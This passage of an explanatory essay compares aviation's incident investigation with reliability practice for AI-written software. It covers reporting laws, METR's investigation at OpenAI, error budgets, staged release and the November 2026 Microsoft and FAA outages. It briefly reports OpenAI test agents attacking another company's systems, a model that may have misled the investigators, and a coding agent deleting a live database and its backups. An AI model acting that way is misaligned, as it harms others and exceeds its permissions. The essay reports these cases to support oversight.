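The government dismissed the board's members in January 2025. At the time, according to Cybersecurity Dive, the board was investigating the hacking of nine American telecommunications companies, which investigators attributed to a group backed by China. MeriTalk reported that four Democratic senators later asked the administration to revive the board. The NTSB has a stronger legal basis because Congress itself charged it with investigating every civil aviation accident, as Homendy (2026) told legislators in *On The NTSB Final Report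 on the DCA Midair Collision*.

Public databases such as the AI Incident Database collect cases in which AI has caused harm or nearly done so. They rely heavily on news coverage, so a case is included only if somebody notices the failure, connects it with AI and makes it public. A pharmacist catching a wrong dose on the screen would rarely make the news. These databases help identify kinds of failure, but their counts have the same weakness as NASA's, and nobody protects the people who could report the missing cases.

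Binding repair orders for software exist in security. In 2021 CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, set deadlines for civilian federal agencies to fix listed flaws that attackers were already using. The order did not apply to private companies.

### What the law requires in December 2026

Several new laws require companies to report incidents, but none was written for ordinary faults in AI-written code.

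| Law | Status | What companies must report |
|---|---|---|
| California's frontier AI law | In force since January 2026 | "Critical safety incidents" with the most powerful models, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 | Similar incidents, within 72 hours |
| EU AI Act: the most capable general-purpose models | Duties began in August 2025 | Serious incidents, without undue delay |
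| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025 | Serious incidents, usually within 15 days |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Reporting duties began on 11 September 2026 | Security flaws that attackers are exploiting, and severe security incidents, with a first warning within 24 hours |

California's law covers events such as a developer losing control of a model in a way that injures someone. If a model writes a dose program with the pounds fault and a child dies, the death would almost certainly fall outside the law, because nobody lost control of the model. Reports under the law are confidential, and the public gets only an anonymised yearly summary.

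The EU's definition of a serious incident is broader, because it includes deaths that an AI system causes indirectly. A death from faulty code might therefore count as a serious incident for the model that wrote the code. But the model's developer would first have to hear about the death and learn that its model had written the code. The dose program itself would usually not count as an AI system, since it is ordinary code that multiplies a weight by a rate.

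The Cyber Resilience Act covers AI-written code because it applies to most commercial software, regardless of who or what wrote it. But the Act is about security, so if a payroll program paid everyone the wrong amount, it would not require a report unless an attack was involved.

Older laws may help more in the pharmacy case. In both the United States and the EU, if a dose program qualifies as a medical device, its manufacturer generally has to report deaths and serious injuries that the program may have caused. This duty still applies if an AI wrote the program, but the manufacturer does not have to disclose that in the report. Regulators could therefore receive reports about ten programs without learning that the same model wrote them all.

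### An outside investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked another company's systems. OpenAI then let outsiders examine the incident. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on 26 August, about six weeks after the period they studied. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR.

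| | NTSB investigation of Flight 1230 | METR investigation at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Basis | A legal duty to investigate | OpenAI's invitation |
| Evidence | JetBlue had to preserve it, and the NTSB can issue subpoenas | OpenAI supplied it, and investigators could ask for more |
| Scope | The NTSB decides | OpenAI set the dates covered |
| Publication | The NTSB decides | OpenAI could remove any non-public information |
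| Corrections | The NTSB recommends, and regulators can order | OpenAI's planned corrections were out of scope |

The investigators expected to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six. They began with about 285 records of individual agents' work. After they pointed out gaps, OpenAI gave them more, bringing the total to about 1,300. They also questioned nine OpenAI researchers. They had far more access than outsiders normally get, and the extra visits show that a cooperative company can improve an investigation while it is under way.

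METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000. The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident, for much of the analysis. They found errors in its work and could not rule out that it had misled them. An aviation investigator would be in a similar position if they had to rely on a suspect flight computer to analyze the flight recorder data.

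The agreement let the investigators describe its terms, and they wrote that, except where noted, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by their findings but admitted that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators had influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less need to worry about being invited.

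A reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a copy of the report on the forum LessWrong, criticised OpenAI for taking credit for an independent investigation conducted under such restrictive terms. The reader wanted investigators to have access like the NTSB's, required by law if necessary, when an incident passes a set level of severity.

### Proposals for an AI investigation board

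METR wants independent investigations to go further. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* explains that investigators would first establish which models were involved, what safeguards were active and how the agents reasoned. They would then look for the cause, for instance in a particular training run, and judge whether the developer's corrections would work. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, and suggests narrower early investigations to publish the basic facts sooner.

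The proposal concerns AI agents that misbehave, but a board could also investigate programs that AI has written. If a program that calculates drug doses caused a patient's death, the board would ask what happened, why the checks missed it and who else uses software with the same fault, much as it would for an AI agent.

Companies have some good reasons for secrecy. A full report could reveal how they train their models or describe a security flaw that others have not yet fixed. Aviation manufacturers have secrets too, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *Investigation Procedures* (2021) includes a procedure for asking the NTSB to withhold information. A board could similarly see everything and withhold whatever would do harm, as long as the board, not the company, made that decision. It could also delay publishing a security flaw until users had time to fix it.

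The volume of software is a harder problem. AI agents drafted roughly 44 million pull requests on GitHub in September 2026. If one in a million eventually caused a serious incident, that month's work would produce about 44 cases. Three investigators spent weeks on one incident at OpenAI.

A board would therefore have to turn most cases away. It could investigate deaths, very large losses and faults that appear in many organisations at once, and leave the rest to a confidential reporting system like NASA's. To handle around 10,000 reports a month, NASA's staff read every report briefly and study only some in depth. This approach would miss some important failures, as aviation's system does.

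Liability is the objection that aviation practice resolves least completely. A company may fear that whatever it tells a board will help somebody sue it. Keeping the board's conclusions out of court would reduce that fear, but lawyers could still get the facts, as they should if a program has killed someone. NASA's reporting system sets a useful limit by protecting people who report mistakes but excluding accidents and crimes. Its main incentive, protecting a person's licence, would not work for programmers, who generally have none. They would need protection from being sacked or sued for reporting.

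Someone would also have to report the failure in the first place. In aviation the airline does this, since it knows that its aircraft dropped even if it doesn't know why. For AI-written software, the report would have to come from the hospital that runs the dose program, since the AI company may never hear of the patient. The hospital would need to save the inputs, the version of the program and a record of which model wrote each part.

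That record matters most when the same fault could exist elsewhere. The FAA could send its order about the A320 to every known American owner because it keeps a register of aircraft. No register lists which programs contain code from a particular AI model, so a board that found the pounds fault in one hospital might have no way to warn other hospitals with the same fault.

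## When failures can be undone

Few software failures need an investigation board. If an update to a photo app mixes up people's captions, the developers can restore the previous version within minutes, and nobody is worse off by the next day. A crew landing an airliner can't undo a mistake this way, and this difference is the best reason to doubt that aviation is the right model for most AI-written software.

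### Why aviation-grade checking can cost more than it saves

Suppose a hairdresser's booking site is down for ten hours a year, and each hour loses $50 of bookings. Aviation-grade checking that cost $100,000 would take 200 years to pay for itself even if it prevented every failure, because it would save only $500 a year. A $300 tool that cut the ten hours to one by automatically restoring the last working version would pay for itself in eight months.

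The cost of reliability also rises steeply as the target approaches 100 per cent, while users gain less and less, according to Datadog's *Solving Reliability Fears With Service Level Objectives*, a talk from Google. If a customer's own internet connection works 99 per cent of the time and the site works 99.99 per cent of the time, the customer can use the site 98.990 per cent of the time. Improving the site to 99.999 per cent would raise that figure to 98.999 per cent, which no customer would notice.

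Slow approval can do harm too. If a team needs a month to approve every change, a fix for a security flaw also takes a month, and attackers can use the flaw in the meantime.

One weakness of the cost argument is that the company that saves money on checking may not be the one harmed if the software fails. If the booking site leaks its customers' phone numbers, the customers get the unwanted calls. AI may also make checking cheaper, because it can write tests and proofs as well as code. But even at a hundredth of the price, aviation-grade checking would take two years to pay for itself, and the hairdresser would still do better to buy the $300 tool first.

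### Error budgets

Large internet services often use a different standard, which Google developed under the name site reliability engineering. A team chooses a target, for example that its service will work 99.9 per cent of the time. The remaining 0.1 per cent is the error budget, the amount of failure the team allows, which is about 43 minutes over 30 days.

| Availability target | Downtime allowed in 30 days |
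|---|---|
| 99% | 7 hours 12 minutes |
| 99.9% | 43 minutes |
| 99.99% | 4 minutes 19 seconds |
| 99.999% | 26 seconds |

Error budgets are based on the idea that 100 per cent reliability is the wrong target for almost everything, although O'Reilly's *Tenets of SRE* names pacemakers and anti-lock brakes as exceptions. A company can use an error budget to settle arguments between developers who want to release new features and engineers who want to keep the service stable. While some of the budget remains, the developers can take risks. Once it is used up, they normally stop releasing features and work on reliability until the service is back within its target.

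Google's *Example Error Budget Policy* also requires a team to hold a review after any single incident that uses more than 20 per cent of its four-week error budget. At a target of 99.9 per cent, that means any outage longer than about eight minutes. The review must produce at least one top-priority task that addresses the root cause.

A target is of little use if nothing happens when a team misses it, so Google's *Implementing SLOs* sets conditions for using an error budget. Everyone in the organisation with a stake in the product must approve the target, but the customers who will suffer the failures need not. The people responsible for meeting the target must agree that they can, and the organisation must commit in writing to using the budget in its decisions.

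An important advantage of error budgets for AI-written software is that a team can use them without knowing who or what wrote each line, because they measure how reliably the service runs. They also show when a team is releasing more changes than it can handle, which is useful because AI makes changes easy to produce and Google's example policy attributes roughly 70 per cent of outages to changes.

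Suppose one change in 1,000 causes a ten-minute outage. A team that makes 3,000 changes a month can expect about 30 minutes of downtime, which is within a 43-minute budget. If AI raises the number of changes to 9,000, the team can expect about 90 minutes. To get back within its budget, the team could shorten the average outage to under five minutes, make changes fail less than half as often, or release fewer changes.

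### Releasing to a few users first

Teams keep outages short and small by releasing a new version in stages.

1. The new version goes to perhaps 1 per cent of users, while everyone else keeps the old one.
2. Monitoring software compares the two versions' failures and speed.
3. If the new version does no worse, the team extends it to 10 per cent of users, then to half, then to all.
4. If it does worse, the team rolls it back, which means returning its users to the old version.

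Developers can also put a new feature behind a feature flag, a switch that turns the feature off without a new release.

Suppose an online shop handles 6,000 payments an hour, and a new version makes one payment in 20 fail. If every customer gets the new version and the team takes an hour to react, 300 payments fail. If only 1 per cent of customers get it, about three of their 60 payments fail. Three failures would still be enough to raise an alarm if the old version fails only once in 200 payments, because it would produce three or more failures in 60 payments only about one time in 280.

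The same test would almost certainly miss a rarer fault. If the new version spoiled one payment in 10,000, the chance of seeing even one failure in the first hour would be only 0.6 per cent. Staged release is therefore very good at limiting faults that appear often and immediately, but a rare fault can still reach every customer.

### Few long failures or many short ones

A service's availability is its average working time between failures divided by the sum of that time and its average repair time. If a service runs for 1,000 hours between failures and each repair takes an hour, its availability is 99.9 per cent. Cutting the repair time to six minutes raises availability to 99.99 per cent, and so does making failures ten times rarer. Faster repair is often much easier, which is why many software teams put so much effort into it.

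Two services can have the same availability and still suit very different users.

| | Few long failures | Many short failures |
|---|---|---|
| Failures per year | 1 | 263 |
| Length of each failure | 8 hours 46 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Availability | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Chance that a failure interrupts a three-hour job | 0.03% | 8.6% |

For email, the short failures are far better than the single long one. Hardly anyone minds if a message arrives two minutes late, but a business may lose a day's work if its email is down from morning to evening. If harm grows with the square of an outage's length, the long failure does 263 times as much harm as all the short ones together.

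For a three-hour calculation that must restart after any interruption, the short failures are worse. The developers could fix this by having the program save its progress every few minutes. An availability target does not distinguish between these services, so a team should also set a limit on its longest outage.

### What fast repair depends on

Pan and colleagues want the failures of AI systems to remain detectable, limited in severity and recoverable. Fast repair of ordinary software depends on much the same conditions. Somebody must notice the failure, its spread must be limited, and the team must be able to restore the previous state.

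Monitoring software mainly detects crashes, delays and error messages. The pharmacy program's wrong doses cause none of these, so the program could meet a target of 99.9 per cent availability every month and nobody would think of rolling it back.

Rolling back a program does not repair the records it has damaged. Suppose a new version of a payroll program miscalculates pension contributions for three months, and the company keeps its backups for 30 days. Every backup contains the mistake. Even if someone found an older copy, restoring it would erase three months of records of new employees and pay rises. The company would have to recalculate each contribution, which it could do only if it had kept the original figures.

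Some failures destroy the means of recovery. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted a start-up's live database and all its volume backups with one command, in nine seconds. Replit, by contrast, was able to restore the database that its agent had deleted. A company can fairly cheaply avoid losing both its data and its backups by keeping a copy that the agent has no permission to delete.

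Other losses are permanent no matter what the company does. After a data leak, engineers can fix the flaw but cannot retrieve the copies strangers have made. If a faulty program causes a patient's death, restoring an earlier version cannot undo the death.

A failure that is minor for one customer can also be serious if thousands of organisations depend on the same supplier. A clinic that loses its email can phone the hospital, unless the hospital's phone system comes from the same supplier and has failed too. Two outages on successive days in November 2026 tested this dependence and the tools meant to make repairs fast.

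### Microsoft's outage of 12 November 2026

At 16:20 UTC on 12 November, Microsoft's email service and many of its office programs began to fail. The disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, a summary of Microsoft's final report. Severity varied by region, but a customer who lost service throughout had more downtime than a 99.9 per cent target allows in two and a half years. Businesses, governments, schools and healthcare providers reported problems, according to ABC News' *Microsoft identifies issues leading to global Outlook outage* (2026).

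As widely reported, the faulty update behind the Microsoft 365 outage had been running for more than three months. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that Microsoft released the update in July for its gateway servers, which pass customers' traffic to its services. Even if Microsoft released it on July 31, the servers ran it for 104 days before the outage. The update had passed its load tests and, until the outage, had caused no trouble anywhere in the world.

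The defect made tasks on a busy server wait for one another until the server ran out of processing power and memory. The problem was worse on machines with more processor cores, but Microsoft had focused its load tests on weaker machines with fewer cores. As with other dormant faults, a long record without failures was little evidence of how the servers would perform under conditions they had not yet run under.

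Microsoft (2026) lists three conditions that together triggered the defect. Planned maintenance had reduced the number of working servers, traffic from the Teams messaging service had moved to the gateways that also handled email, and North American use was at its daily peak. Microsoft considered this combination normal and said it would have caused no disruption without the defect.

The preliminary report put the lost capacity at nearly 14 per cent, which would leave each remaining server with about 16 per cent more work. Moving traffic from a broken server to a healthy one normally contains a failure, but here the healthy server then failed in the same way each time. Within two hours, more than 80 per cent of the servers had stopped responding.

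Recovery was slow because waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers again as soon as they restarted. Charles Lamanna, a Microsoft executive, wrote that rollback, staged release and feature flags could not quickly reverse the change because it was several months old. Going back to the previous version is usually easy, but after three months many later changes may depend on the one being reversed. Microsoft's engineers had to write a new update to restore the earlier behaviour.

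### The ground stop of 13 November 2026

The next day, a failure in the network that carries radio and radar data for American air traffic controllers led the government to halt departures across the country. The problem began at about 3:30 p.m. Eastern time, according to the FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* page. Hanson (2026) reports in *New ground stop details emerge ahead of Duffy, FAA chief grilling* that it affected 17 of the FAA's 22 en route traffic centres and that flights resumed at 8:15 p.m.

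L3Harris (2026), the contractor that runs the network, said that two types of router were incompatible and that a recent change from copper to fibre-optic cable had made this worse. Despite years of testing, the routers overwhelmed the network with messages. FAA head Bryan Bedford gave Congress an account with a different emphasis on 1 December. In ABC News' *FAA chief says 'bad installation' of router led to nationwide ground stop* (2026), Bedford calls a "bad installation" the preliminary root cause and says a fault in the main fibre line kept the new router from configuring itself properly. Both accounts may be partly right, but L3Harris has an interest in blaming the equipment and the FAA in blaming its contractor's work.

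The network stabilized after L3Harris blocked traffic from two sites, one in Arkansas and one in Texas. The FAA then disabled the relevant function on about 60 similar routers, according to Scribner's *What we know about what caused the FAA's nationwide ground stop* (2026). Blocking the source of a failure can be as useful as rollback, but engineers have to find it first. Roda writes in *When nobody checks the work* that the controllers' backup communications ran on the same network, so the controllers had no independent alternative in the meantime.

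Halting departures sacrificed availability to protect safety, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Airlines cancelled more than 12,000 flights that day. Repairing the network did not restore those flights, and airlines then had to move crews and aircraft back into position. The FAA said not all the cancellations resulted from the ground stop, according to EconoTimes' *FAA Network Instability Disrupts 17 Centers, Prompts Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026).

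### Whether AI had a part in either outage

As Roda notes, nobody has linked either outage to AI. The FAA had expanded an AI system for planning air traffic three days before the ground stop, but officials did not link the stop to the expansion.

Microsoft ruled out AI agents as a cause in its first public explanation, according to Gupta's *Microsoft apologises for 24-hour global outage, blames tech glitch* (2026). Microsoft initially blamed a network capacity upgrade but later revised that explanation. Woodruff describes the code in the July update as human-written, which may well be right, but Microsoft's statement about agents does not establish who or what wrote it.

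The outages are therefore no evidence that AI-written code is unreliable. Woodruff uses them to argue instead that careful human engineers already produce systems nobody fully understands, and that AI is now adding changes faster than people can read them. The outages support the first claim well. They also show that rollback has limits, which apply to AI-written code too.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

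The faulty CrowdStrike update of 19 July 2024 crashed Windows at once, because it made the company's security program try to read a 21st piece of input when only 20 were available. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then millions of computers had crashed. Many crashed again whenever they restarted, so they could not download the correction, and technicians had to repair them by hand. Roughly 99 per cent of the company's Windows installations were back online after about ten days.

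CrowdStrike released its main program in stages but sent this kind of update to all customers at once. If it had started with 1 per cent of the computers and watched them, about 85,000 might have crashed instead of 8.5 million. The company has since begun releasing these updates in stages.

| | CrowdStrike, 2024 | Microsoft, 2026 | FAA network, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| When the failure came | As soon as computers loaded the update | More than three months after the update | During work on the network |
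| How it spread | The update went to all customers together | Traffic moved from failed servers to healthy ones | Messages flooded a shared network |
| What made repair hard | Crashed computers could not download the correction | The change was too old to reverse quickly | The backup used the same network |
| How it ended | Technicians repaired computers by hand | Engineers wrote a new update | L3Harris blocked two sites |

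Staged release would probably have prevented most of the CrowdStrike damage. It would have caught Microsoft's defect only if an early stage had combined large servers, reduced capacity and peak traffic. A team that relies on rollback should therefore also practise recovering from a fault that is several months old and has already reached every machine.

### Choosing a standard for a program

The choice between fast repair and aviation's emphasis on prevention depends on what a failure would do. A team can make it as follows.

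1. List the ways in which the finished product could harm people, including people who never chose to use it.
2. For each one, work out who would notice and how soon.
3. Estimate how much harm would happen before the team could stop it, assuming that every copy fails on the same day.
4. Check whether the team could restore what people had lost, preferably by practising on a copy of the real system.
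5. If people would notice quickly, the harm would be small and the team could restore everything, use an error budget, staged release and rollback.
6. Otherwise, try to change the product, for instance by adding a delay, a limit or a separate backup, and assess it again.
7. If the harm would still be serious or permanent, require evidence before release. The more severe the harm, on a scale like aviation's severity classes, the stronger the evidence should be.

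One product may need both standards, because its possible failures differ. The team should also repeat the assessment when people start using the product for something new.

The worst likely failure of a personal website with holiday photographs is that it disappears for a weekend, and the owner can restore it from a copy. So 99 per cent availability is enough, and an AI can write and release the code without anyone reading it. But if the AI adds a contact form that stores visitors' addresses, those addresses could leak, and the owner could not undo that. The simplest solution is to have the form send an email and store nothing.

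Suppose a payroll system pays 2,000 employees about $4,000 a month each. The page where they view old payslips can have an ordinary error budget, since nobody suffers much if it is down for an hour. Wrong payments are more serious, because an underpaid employee may miss a rent payment before the company corrects the mistake.

The company can make most of these mistakes reversible by calculating pay three days before sending any money. During those days, the system holds any payment that has changed by more than 10 per cent without a recorded reason. This check would miss a fault that underpaid everybody by 1 per cent, or $40 each, but a comparison of the monthly totals would show a drop of $80,000. The company could also run an AI-written replacement alongside the old program for a few months before using it to pay anyone. Delays do not help with a leak of salaries and bank details, so the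 code that controls access to them needs careful independent review before release.

An infusion pump delivers a drug into a patient's vein at a set rate. If a fault makes the pump deliver 50 millilitres an hour instead of 5, the patient receives 100 minutes' worth of the drug in ten minutes. With a powerful drug, the patient could die before a nurse noticed. Stopping the pump is not always safe either, because some patients need a continuous supply to maintain their blood pressure. A budget of 43 minutes a month would be unacceptable here, since one failure of that length could kill the patient.

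The code that controls the flow therefore needs something close to aviation's approach, whether a person or an AI wrote it. That means reviewed requirements, tests or proofs based on them, a separate device that limits the flow, and a regulator's approval before any patient depends on it. Staged release is still worth adding afterwards, because if a hospital updates a few pumps first, a fault that everyone missed will not affect every patient at once. The part of the software that sends usage records to the hospital's computers can have an ordinary error budget if its failure cannot affect the flow.
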